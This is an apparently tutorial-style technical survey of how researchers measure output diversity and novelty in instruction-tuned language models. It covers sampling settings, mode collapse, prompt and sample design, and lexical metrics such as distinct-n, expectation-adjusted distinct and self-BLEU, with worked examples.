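# Measuring output diversity and novelty in aligned language models

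## What is being measured, and why tuned models raise the question

Output diversity is the degree to which a language model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same prompt many times and scoring the answers as a set. Novelty is the degree to which an output differs from a stated body of earlier text. Both matter most for prompts with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a story, a joke or a name for a shop. Interest in them has grown since companies began tuning their models to follow instructions, because tuned models tend to repeat the same few answers. Researchers have proposed several dozen metrics of diversity, which do not always agree.

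Most testing of language models ignores output diversity. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judged a model by a single output or its best one. Such a test gives the same score to a model with one good answer and a model with twenty.

### A model is a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

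P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A program writes an answer by drawing one token according to the model's next-token probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and each answer a user sees is one draw from it.

Diversity is a property of that distribution. Nobody can list every possible answer with its probability, so researchers estimate diversity from several answers to the same prompt, called a response set. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, define a diversity metric as a function that takes a response set and returns a number. A model's overall score is the average of that number over many prompts.

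A small sample of responses can make a varied model look repetitive, and it will usually miss the rare ideas. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river in 60% of responses, a thief in 30% and a loom in 10%. If we draw four responses, all four will be rivers in about 13% of cases (0.6⁴), and the loom will be missing in about two-thirds (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### From base model to tuned model

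A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any tuning on instructions or preferences. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually open example, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more that favoured mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given "Write a metaphor about time", it may write a metaphor, or it may add another exercise as if the prompt were part of a worksheet.

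The label "base model" is imprecise. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token stage, so their base model had already been trained on some of the material later used in tuning.

Tuning has up to three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference tuning then trains it on judgments of which of two answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) established the usual method. After SFT, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output human labellers would prefer, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less computation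 and learns from the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

In the remaining stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives an answer a fixed reward if a checking function finds it correct and zero otherwise. This suits mathematics and instructions such as a word limit, but it does not directly reward a good metaphor.

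Developers combine the stages differently. Olmo 3's developers trained the version that reasons before it answers on about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RLVR prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They trained another version, RL-Zero, by applying RLVR directly to the base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that reasoning and agent projects often skip preference tuning. Tuned models can therefore have quite different training histories, and a finding about one recipe may not hold for another.

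A small experiment shows how reinforcement learning can change a model's output distribution. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing one film quotation about a box of chocolates, and gave nothing for a near miss. One model, Qwen2-7B, produced the line in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, never produced it before training and never learned to. With this all-or-nothing reward, training moved probability towards an output the model already produced occasionally. Rewarding partial progress can teach a model more. On one competition mathematics problem, it raised a model's accuracy from about 4% to 92%, while the all-or-nothing reward raised it to only 10%.

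Many recipes also keep the model close to its starting point. Clay and colleagues write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new distribution moves away from the old one. The penalty is optional, and the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 omits it.

Concentrating probability on one answer is appropriate when the prompt has one right answer, but on an open prompt it takes probability away from answers that were just as good.

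### Temperature and top-p

Two sampling settings change the distribution after training. One is temperature, t, which acts on the raw score u that the model gives each token. The token's probability becomes exp(u/t) divided by the sum of exp(u/t) over the whole vocabulary. At t = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Suppose the model from the earlier example gives river, thief and loom probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% as the word after "Time is a". At t = 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At t = 2, they become about 47%, 33% and 19%.

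Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens, whereas temperature only reshapes the probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p as nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. In the example, setting p = 0.9 leaves river at two-thirds and thief at one-third, and loom can no longer appear.

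Samplers cut off unlikely tokens because the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a nonzero probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that this includes absurd continuations. Each is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and over a long text some will come up. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, a base model from 2019, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Plain sampling soon produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

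A diversity score thus describes a model together with its settings, and a fair comparison has to state both. Researchers cannot always choose those settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that temperature and top-p can be set only when the model's reasoning is switched off. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists both settings as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7.

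### Mode collapse

The main concern about tuned models is mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers. A mode is a peak in a distribution. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that could become more repetitive as training continued. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) was an early work to apply the term to tuned language models. Across 4,374 stories, it found that those from gpt-3.5-turbo were more generic and repetitive than those from OpenAI's earlier aligned models, and it suggested that too much alignment was the cause.

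Not all papers define mode collapse the same way. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) defines it as overfitting to a small set of samples during training, which builds a cause into the definition. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it by its result, a narrow set of responses favoured over the wider range of plausible ones. The second definition is safer for measurement because a set of responses can show repetition without showing its cause.

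The prompt "Write a metaphor about time" has become a standard illustration of how similar model outputs can be. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to it from each of 25 models and plotted all 1,250 by meaning. The answers formed two visible groups, a large one centred on time as a river and a smaller one centred on time as a weaver. A two-dimensional plot hides finer differences, but a crowd of people would be very unlikely to settle on only two images.

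A distribution can also be too spread out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats too little spread and too much as opposite departures from a target distribution. For some prompts the target is clear. A model asked to roll a 20-sided die should give each number one time in twenty. But no one can write down the right distribution of metaphors about time, so for prompts like that, researchers have to specify what kind of variety they want in some other way.

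### Form, content, novelty and quality

Form diversity is variety in words, phrases and sentence structure. Content diversity is variety in the ideas, plots, answers or stances expressed. Tevet and Berant illustrate the difference with two sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" The first set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" The second includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but every reply in the second means roughly "nothing happened". The two kinds of diversity can also move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that tuning made a model's wording more varied but its meaning less varied.

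Deciding whether two answers differ in content requires a rule. Zhang and colleagues propose functional equivalence, which treats two outputs as equivalent if a user who has seen one would gain nothing from the other. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The rule fits what people want from variety, but its results depend on the user. Someone looking for an image gains nothing from seeing the same river image in different words, while a songwriter who has already chosen the river and needs a line that scans may gain a good deal.

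Novelty is measured against text outside the response set. "Time is a thief" and "Time is a river" differ in content, but neither is novel, because both comparisons are old. Four rewordings of a comparison that nobody had made before would all be novel but show almost no content diversity. Usage varies here too. Zhang and colleagues call an answer "novel" when it differs from the earlier answers in the same set, which is diversity in the sense used here. A claim of novelty therefore means little unless its author names the body of text used for comparison.

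Quality is how well a single answer does what the prompt asked. It has to be measured alongside diversity because the easiest way to produce varied answers is to produce random ones. Tevet and Berant describe the extreme case, a model that assigns every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which is the most spread-out distribution possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, two of its four-word answers would match about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, but if the prompt asked for a metaphor, almost none of the answers would be one.

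Clay and colleagues produced something close to this in a real model. They trained a version of Olmo 3 on 10,000 mixed prompts with random rewards. Around step 400 the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over next tokens, rose sharply, and its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following collapsed. When they used only 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly, and the score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 86% to about 32%. Quality fell whether entropy rose or fell, so a measure of spread cannot be used as a measure of quality.

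### Three answer sets about time

Three invented response sets to "Write a metaphor about time" pull these properties apart.

| Set | Answers | Form | Content | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | "Time is a river that never stops"; "Time is a stream always flowing on"; "Like a river, time keeps moving"; "Time flows past us like water" | Wording and structure vary | One idea, flowing water | Usable |
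| Q | "Time is a thief"; "Time is a river"; "Time is a debt"; "Time is a loom" | One frame, only the last word changes | Four ideas | Usable |
| R | "lamp seven of quickly"; "orange because tin Tuesday"; "nor velvet eleven bark"; "spoon glacier hum under" | No word appears twice | No ideas to compare | None |

A metric of creatively useful variety should rank Q above both P and R, because Q offers four ways to think about time, while P offers one and R offers nothing that answers the prompt. A metric that ranks P above Q is measuring differences in wording. A metric that ranks R first may be a sound measure of spread, since R is the most scattered of the three, but its score should be paired with a measure of quality before anyone interprets it as creativity.

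The test doesn't specify how P and R should be ranked, because repetition and nonsense are different faults and which is worse depends on the use. The answers in P are six or seven words long and those in Q and R are four, so a metric that is sensitive to length could get the order right or wrong for that reason alone. Passing on twelve short sentences doesn't prove that a metric will work on stories or essays, but a metric should be able to pass a test this simple.

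## Choosing the prompts and drawing the samples

Before computing any metric, a researcher has to choose the prompts, their format, the sampling settings and the number of answers to collect. Each of these choices can change which of two models looks more varied.

### One prompt, many prompts or many models

Most studies score the answers that one model gives to one prompt. This is the variety a user meets on asking again.

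A model can also repeat itself from one prompt to the next, which scores computed within each prompt cannot show. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 five-sentence stories from each of two models, using 1,000 prompts that each required a different set of three words. The stories' openings still tended to follow the same grammatical patterns.

Comparisons across models show how much variety a whole population of users receives. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, neither model's output is varied, but their users together see two ideas. The plot by Jiang and colleagues showed repetition across models, with 25 models producing two main images of time.

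Mixing the levels causes errors. Suppose a model always compares time to a river and hope to a candle. Each response set contains one idea. If we pool the answers to both prompts, the pool contains two ideas, but the second comes from our choice of prompts, not from variation in the model's answers to either one.

### Which prompts call for variety

What should differ between good answers depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a story twice probably wants two different stories, but the answer to 17 × 24 should be 408 every time. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight kinds on this basis.

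| Kind of task | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of a six-sided die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
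| Factual explanation | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, tone, setting and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view taken |

To check the scheme, 22 people judged 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. Half decided whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half applied the criterion for that kind of task. The majority verdicts of the two halves correlated at 0.90, so the criteria come close to what people notice without guidance. Raters agreed 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer and 74% of the time on creative writing. The study left out mathematics problems because the raters lacked the training to judge them.

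The raters judged only whether answers differed, not whether they wanted them to differ. The claim that variety is welcome in one kind of task and unwelcome in another therefore still rests on the researchers' judgement, though few people would dispute it for most of the table.

Adding variety without regard to the kind of task can produce wrong answers. On questions with one correct answer, Jain and colleagues found that higher temperatures and general instructions to vary the response produced about two different answers in five attempts, so at least one was wrong. On mathematics problems, the general instructions did not produce different methods, but asking for a different method produced two or three. The benchmarks NoveltyBench, by Zhang and colleagues, and Infinity-Chat, by Jiang and colleagues, contain only open-ended prompts, so a technique that adds variety everywhere could do well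 on both and still make factual answers worse.

Advice is the hardest case. A request for a car recommendation usually leaves out the budget, the size of the family and the state of the roads, so many cars are defensible. A model that always names the same one steers every undecided buyer to a single manufacturer. But an adviser who changes a recommendation when the facts are the same looks arbitrary, and if one car is better value than the rest, repeating it is good advice. An answer that sets out four cars for four kinds of driver would serve many buyers best, but if the model gives the same four every time, a metric that compares whole answers will show no variety. A study should therefore report its results on advice separately from its results on fiction.

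### Temperature and matched settings

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested the common belief that raising the temperature makes a model more creative. It used one model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, one prompt, "Write a story", and seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people each rated five stories, judging novelty against the story the model writes when it always takes the most likely token. Each extra point of temperature raised novelty by 0.31 on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points across the full range, and made the stories 0.24 points harder to follow.

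This small effect may be due in part to the set-up, which restricted the model to the 50 most likely tokens at each step and so limited the effect of a high temperature. Later work also found that temperature adds variety, but that other changes can match it. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-8B produced about as many distinct answers at temperature 1.0 when it reasoned in a different language for each sample as it did at 2.0 when it reasoned only in English.

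Every sampling setting trades quality against diversity, so comparing two models at a single setting can mislead. In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-2 with a range of values for temperature, top-p and top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens. When these methods were matched for diversity, their quality was about equal. That result comes from a small, old model continuing news text, but the procedure is still the fairest available. It plots quality against diversity over many settings to check whether one model's curve lies above the other's.

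A full sweep takes a lot of compute, so most researchers choose between matched settings and each model's recommended ones. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every version of Olmo 3, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Running the base model at 1.0 would very probably have widened its lead in diversity. Matched settings are better for studying what training did to the model, while recommended settings are better for studying what users will get. Some models do not let users set a temperature, so researchers can use them only to study what users will get.

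Even when two models are sampled at the same temperature, the measured difference in their diversity depends on which temperature is used. Suppose a base model has the earlier probabilities for river, thief and loom (60%, 30% and 10%) and a tuned model has 95%, 4% and 1%. At t = 1, two answers from the base model differ 54% of the time and two from the tuned model 9.6% of the time, a ratio of nearly 6. At t = 0.5, the figures are 35% and 0.4%, a ratio of about 90. A finding that tuning removed some percentage of a model's diversity therefore holds only at the temperature tested.

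### Chat templates and prompts for base models

Tuned models normally receive a prompt inside a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction on five tuned models and nine tasks. Output was less varied with the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, the average distance in meaning between two answers was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. In another test, the researchers asked 1,024 times for a random news item. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

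Raising the temperature added less variety with the template than without it. Telling the model to be creative did not make up the difference either. In one test on short stories, doing so raised the templated score from 0.20 to 0.23, while the bare instruction scored 0.38. Using plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, with no special markers, also produced less variety than the bare instruction.

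A model trained with a template may not respond to a bare instruction as a request, so some of the extra variety may come from responses that don't follow the instruction. Yun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in several formats, and their results partly support this objection. The model trained with a template solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template and 24% without it. But a version trained on bare instructions solved 44% without a template, and its stories were still more varied than those of the templated model (0.53 against 0.42). The template itself therefore seems to make stories less varied, although the templated model gave more varied book recommendations.

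A base model has no chat template. If a researcher gives the base model plain text and the tuned model a template, the gap between them combines the effects of training and format. Running the tuned model with and without the template helps separate the two effects.

The base model also has to attempt the task. If it treats the prompt as part of a worksheet and writes more exercises instead, these off-task outputs will score as highly varied. The usual remedy is to give the model an opening to complete, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", or to put a few finished examples before the request. Both can narrow the output. The opening fixes the sentence structure, which removes most diversity of form and excludes metaphors that don't fit that structure. The examples show what sort of answer is expected, so three familiar metaphors can lead the model to write another familiar one.

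Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that familiar examples or an assistant-style greeting made base models' metaphors much more alike than a simple opening did. They left base models out of their main comparison of training stages because task-specific prompts would have confounded it. Researchers who include a base model should try several prompts and report the share of outputs that attempted the task under each one.

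### Length and reasoning traces

Many diversity metrics favour short texts. One of the simplest is the type–token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. A four-word metaphor easily scores 1, but a 300-word story cannot because it has to reuse words such as "the" and "and".

Deshpande and colleagues showed that this bias can affect training as well as measurement. To tune models towards more diverse stories, they chose pairs of stories and marked the more diverse one as preferred. With an earlier selection method that ignored length, the preferred stories were 50 words shorter on average than the rejected ones. When they required the two stories to be within five words of each other, the average gap fell to about one word. Longer texts repeat more words whether they are scored singly or in sets, but these scores describe single stories, so a bias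 of the same size may not appear in scores for response sets.

Researchers can ask for answers of a fixed length, compare only answers of similar length, or use a metric that corrects for length. Cutting every answer to the same length is simpler, but it may remove the part where stories diverge. Yun and colleagues found that bare instructions produced answers that varied more in length, which might account for part of the extra distance between those answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that length did not explain how their models ranked.

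For models that reason before answering, researchers must also choose whether to score the reasoning trace. Karouzos and colleagues and Xu and Zhang both discard it and score only the final answer. This is clearly right for a metaphor, since hundreds of words of deliberation would outweigh the four words the user asked for. It is less clear for a mathematics problem, where the method should vary but the answer should not. If the method appears only in the trace, scoring the answer alone misses the only useful variety.

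A reasoning trace can affect the diversity score even when it is discarded before scoring. Xu and Zhang kept Qwen3-8B's final answers in English and found that 29% were distinct when the model reasoned in English, compared with an average of 36% when it reasoned in one of 14 other languages. Rated quality fell by only about one point out of 100. A study should therefore state whether reasoning was on and whether the score includes the trace.

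### How many samples to draw

The percentages from Xu and Zhang are the number of distinct answers divided by the number drawn, which was 15 per prompt. A score of this kind falls as the sample grows. For the base model in the river, thief and loom example, the expected number of distinct ideas in n answers is

3 − 0.4ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 2.2 distinct ideas in 5 answers and 2.8 in 15, so the share of distinct answers drops from 45% to 19% even though the model is the same. Real models behave similarly. When Xu and Zhang increased the sample from 1 to 200, the number of distinct answers grew more and more slowly.

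Sample size can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has three equally likely ideas, while model B has one idea with a probability of 80% and 20 others at 1% each. On average, 5 answers from A contain 2.6 different ideas, and 5 from B contain 2.0. With 50 answers, the averages are 3.0 for A and 8.9 for B. Which model gives a user more ideas therefore depends on how many answers the user reads.

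Averages over pairs of answers avoid this problem. The chance that two answers from the base model differ is 54% however many we draw, and a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. Researchers who use scores based on counting need to draw the same number of answers from every model, or plot the count against the number drawn. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, as a few recent designs show.

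| Study | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 344 | 5 | Low, medium and high |
| Yun and colleagues, stories and common sense | 512 per task | 10 | 1.0 |
| Xu and Zhang | 100 per benchmark | 15 | 0.6 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | About 500 for most tasks | 16 | 0.6 |
| Fortier and colleagues, training stages | 100 | 50 | 1.0 |

### Averaging and uncertainty

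A model's average diversity score depends on which prompts are used. Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between their base model's outputs and got 0.54 on story prompts and 0.17 on school mathematics. Averaging over their 15 tasks gives a loss of variety in mathematics the same weight as a loss in stories, so the results for each task are more informative than the average.

Since prompts differ so much, both models should answer the same ones, and the analysis should use the difference between their scores on each prompt. The variance of that difference is

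Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance between two models' scores is large when the prompts that produce varied answers from one model also do so from the other. Fortier and colleagues ranked 100 prompts by the similarity of their answers at each successive stage of tuning, and the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the standard error of the difference to about a third. Without pairing, the same precision would require ten times as many prompts.

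Researchers often use bootstrapping to put a margin of error on the average difference between models. They draw prompts at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original, and then recalculate the average difference. They repeat this several thousand times, and the range covering the middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error.

Resampling to estimate the margin of error should draw whole prompts, each with all its responses. A study with 100 prompts and 50 responses to each has 5,000 responses in total and 122,500 within-prompt pairs, but for a claim about prompts in general, its sample size is 100. Treating the responses or pairs as independent makes the margin of error for such a claim far too small.

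Resampling individual outputs also distorts the diversity score. If we draw 16 answers with replacement from a set of 16, about 10 of the originals appear on average. Copies of the same answer have zero distance between them, which lowers the average distance between pairs by about one-sixteenth.

With a limited sampling budget, adding prompts usually improves an average more than drawing extra answers to the same prompts, although finding a model's rare ideas takes many answers to each prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues used one prompt to generate 100 stories at each temperature for their computer analysis. A thousand more stories would have made the results for that prompt more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether temperature has the same effect on other prompts.

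## Scoring variety in words and phrases

The oldest diversity scores compare wording but not meaning. They take little compute, and researchers still report them widely. Most count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Time is a" is a 3-gram that contains two 2-grams, or bigrams: "time is" and "is a".

### Distinct-n

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) introduced distinct-n to measure a fault in early neural chatbots, which gave the same safe replies to almost any message. Four stock lines, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of all replies from one model trained on film subtitles. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words across all responses (the type–token ratio). Distinct-2 is the same ratio for bigrams.

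The three sets of metaphors about time show that distinct-n does not measure variety of ideas. Set P rewords one idea four times, set Q puts four ideas into one frame ("Time is a thief", "Time is a river"), and set R is nonsense. Ignoring case and punctuation, P has 18 different words out of 26, so its distinct-1 is 0.69. Q has 7 out of 16, or 0.44, and R scores 1. Distinct-2 is 19/22 = 0.86 for P, 6/12 = 0.50 for Q and 1 for R. Q should rank first but ranks last on both measures, because 12 of its 16 words are "time is a" repeated and each idea takes up only one word.

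Papers define distinct-2 differently. Li and colleagues divided the number of different bigrams by the total number of words, whereas many later versions divide by the total number of bigrams. Under the original definition, P, Q and R score 0.73, 0.38 and 0.75, so even a set with no repeated bigram scores below 1.

Distinct-n also ignores how often each n-gram recurs. Nadeem and colleagues used n-gram entropy, which takes frequency into account. If r is an n-gram's share of all the n-grams in the collection, the entropy is the sum of −r log r over each distinct n-gram. For single words, using base-2 logarithms, this gives 2.50 bits for Q, 3.98 for P and 4.00 for R, the same order as before.

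More varied wording does not necessarily make replies better. In Li and colleagues' tests on Twitter conversations, an older system built on machine translation had a distinct-1 of 0.098, nearly twice the 0.051 of their best model. The researchers told human judges to favour replies that fitted the conversation, and the judges preferred the replies from the researchers' model.

### Correcting for length

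Li and colleagues divided by the number of words so that long replies would not score higher just for being long. This overcorrects, because the type–token ratio favours short texts. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists using this ratio to study children's speech had met the same problem decades earlier, as the ratio fell when a child said more.

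Drawing more responses also lowers the score. If a model wrote 16 metaphors in Q's frame, each ending in a different word, distinct-1 would be 19/64, or 0.30. Any four of those metaphors would score 7/16, or 0.44, although neither set repeats an idea.

Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). It compares the number of different words with the number that random drawing would produce. Suppose a vocabulary has V equally likely words and we draw C of them. The chance that a particular word never comes up is ((V−1)/V)^C, so the expected number of different words is V[1 − ((V−1)/V)^C]. If the responses contain N different words, then

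EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V−1)/V)^C])

In 10,000 random draws from a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the expected number of different words is about 8,504. In 100,000 draws, it is about 28,930. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.85 to 0.29 even though the source of the words is the same, while EAD would stay at about 1. In Liu and colleagues' test of dialogue systems, two systems tied on distinct-1, but one's replies averaged 9.9 words and the other's 8.7. EAD ranked the system with longer replies higher, as human raters did.

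The correction is effective only for large collections. Set P has 26 words, and the expected number of different words in 26 draws is 25.99, so its score stays at 0.69. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAD to single texts and describes it as independent of length. But for a 500-word story and a vocabulary of 30,000, the expected number of different words is about 496, so EAD differs from the uncorrected ratio by less than 1%.

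This happens because the formula treats all words as equally likely, whereas real text starts repeating words like "the" and "and" within the first few sentences. Liu and colleagues assumed equal probabilities because the true ones are hard to compute. They found that EAD held steady across lengths on film subtitles and Reddit posts but still fell with length on Twitter, and they advise checking whether it holds steady on the data at hand before using it.

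A simpler remedy is to score the same amount of text from every model. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, drew 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's outputs and calculated the share that were distinct. Another method averages this share over a sliding window of fixed length. Guo and colleagues decided against it because a phrase that recurs thousands of words later falls outside the window, and repetition between separate responses is usually that far apart.

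### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score for machine translation that measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in reference translations by people. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, applied it to a model's own outputs to detect mode collapse in generative adversarial networks. Self-BLEU takes four steps:

1. Take one response and treat all the others as references.
2. Find the share of its single words that appear in the references (p₁), then the shares of its 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams (p₂, p₃ and p₄).
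3. Calculate BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼, where B is a penalty for responses shorter than the references.
4. Repeat for every response and take the average.

A high score means that the responses share a lot of wording, so lower scores indicate more variety.

Take "Time is a thief" from set Q. Three of its four words appear in the other answers, as do two of its three bigrams and one of its two 3-grams. Its only 4-gram is the whole sentence, which appears nowhere else. That makes p₄ zero, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The longest phrase that a researcher chooses to count therefore decides the result:

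| Longest phrase counted | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 words | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 4 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Self-BLEU, like distinct-n, wrongly rates Q the least varied when it counts phrases of up to two or three words. When it counts phrases of up to four words, the usual choice for BLEU, it gives all three sets the score for perfect variety.

Software often avoids these zeros by smoothing, which replaces a zero with a small positive number. The choice of smoothing rule matters on short texts. Replacing the zero count in Q with 0.1 gives a four-word score of 0.40, while adding one to the top and bottom of every fraction for phrases longer than one word gives 0.66. A self-BLEU score for one-line answers means little unless the paper states the smoothing rule.

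Phrase length also changes rankings on larger samples. Zhu and colleagues trained several models on image captions and reported self-BLEU with maximum phrase lengths of two to five words. With a maximum of two, SeqGAN looked slightly more repetitive than TextGAN (0.950 versus 0.942). With a maximum of three, TextGAN looked much more repetitive than SeqGAN (0.931 versus 0.840).

Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of responses, because each additional reference gives a phrase another chance to match. This number varies widely across published studies. Holtzman and colleagues compared each of 1,000 texts with 4,999 others, while *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used five responses per prompt. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) used 1,000 sentences after finding that Zhu and colleagues' paper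 did not make clear how many it used. A variant in *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) computes BLEU for each pair of responses and averages over the pairs, so its expected value does not depend on the number of responses.

The software itself has caused errors. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reported a bug in the original code, which kept the references from the first evaluation and compared all later outputs with them. The 2025 paper on diffusion models found no standard implementation and very large differences between the versions in use. It also said that the original code may include each sentence among its own references, which would raise scores sharply. The definition in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explicitly excludes each sentence from its own references.

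The unit of counting can also differ. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) computed self-BLEU without first splitting responses into words, because high-temperature samples contained non-word strings with no spaces between them. With this many choices, self-BLEU scores are comparable only when they come from the same code and settings.

### Compression, long repeats and templates

A file compressor can find repetition quickly. The common compressor gzip replaces a string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the size of all the responses joined together divided by their size after compression. A higher ratio means more repetition.

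Gzip detects repeats only within 32 kilobytes of each other, or about 5,500 words of English, so the order of the responses can affect the result. It is also unsuitable for very small sets such as Q, which is only about 60 characters long, because it adds at least 18 bytes to every file.

Self-repetition measures how often longer phrases recur word for word across responses. For each response, we take every 4-gram and count how many other responses contain it. We add up these counts, add one and take the logarithm, then average over the responses. Suppose 16 stories all end with the same eight-word sentence and otherwise share no 4-grams. The sentence contains five 4-grams, each found in 15 other stories. Each story's counts therefore add up to 75, and its score is ln 76, or about 4.3. Sets P, Q and R all score zero because no two answers share a 4-gram.

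A model can also reuse a sentence pattern while changing the words. A program can find these patterns by labelling each word with its part of speech and looking for recurring sequences of labels, called syntactic templates. All four answers in Q follow the template noun, verb, article, noun. The story openings that Deshpande and colleagues studied are a larger-scale example. Compressing the labels instead of the words gives a part-of-speech compression ratio, a single number that measures this kind of repetition. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that models often memorise templates during pretraining and that later tuning rarely overwrites them.

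### Which scores duplicate one another

In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) compared these scores to find out which are worth reporting together. They had six tuned models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, summarise 500 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. They scored each model's summaries as a collection, and did the same for the articles, the articles' first three sentences and human-written summaries. They then calculated how closely the scores agreed.

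Length distorted many of the results. Scores based on the share of distinct words correlated strongly with length, those based on comparing pairs of texts correlated moderately, and self-BLEU correlated weakly. On CNN/DailyMail, the full articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, compared with 2.37 for their first three sentences. The difference came from the articles' length rather than from more repetitive writing.

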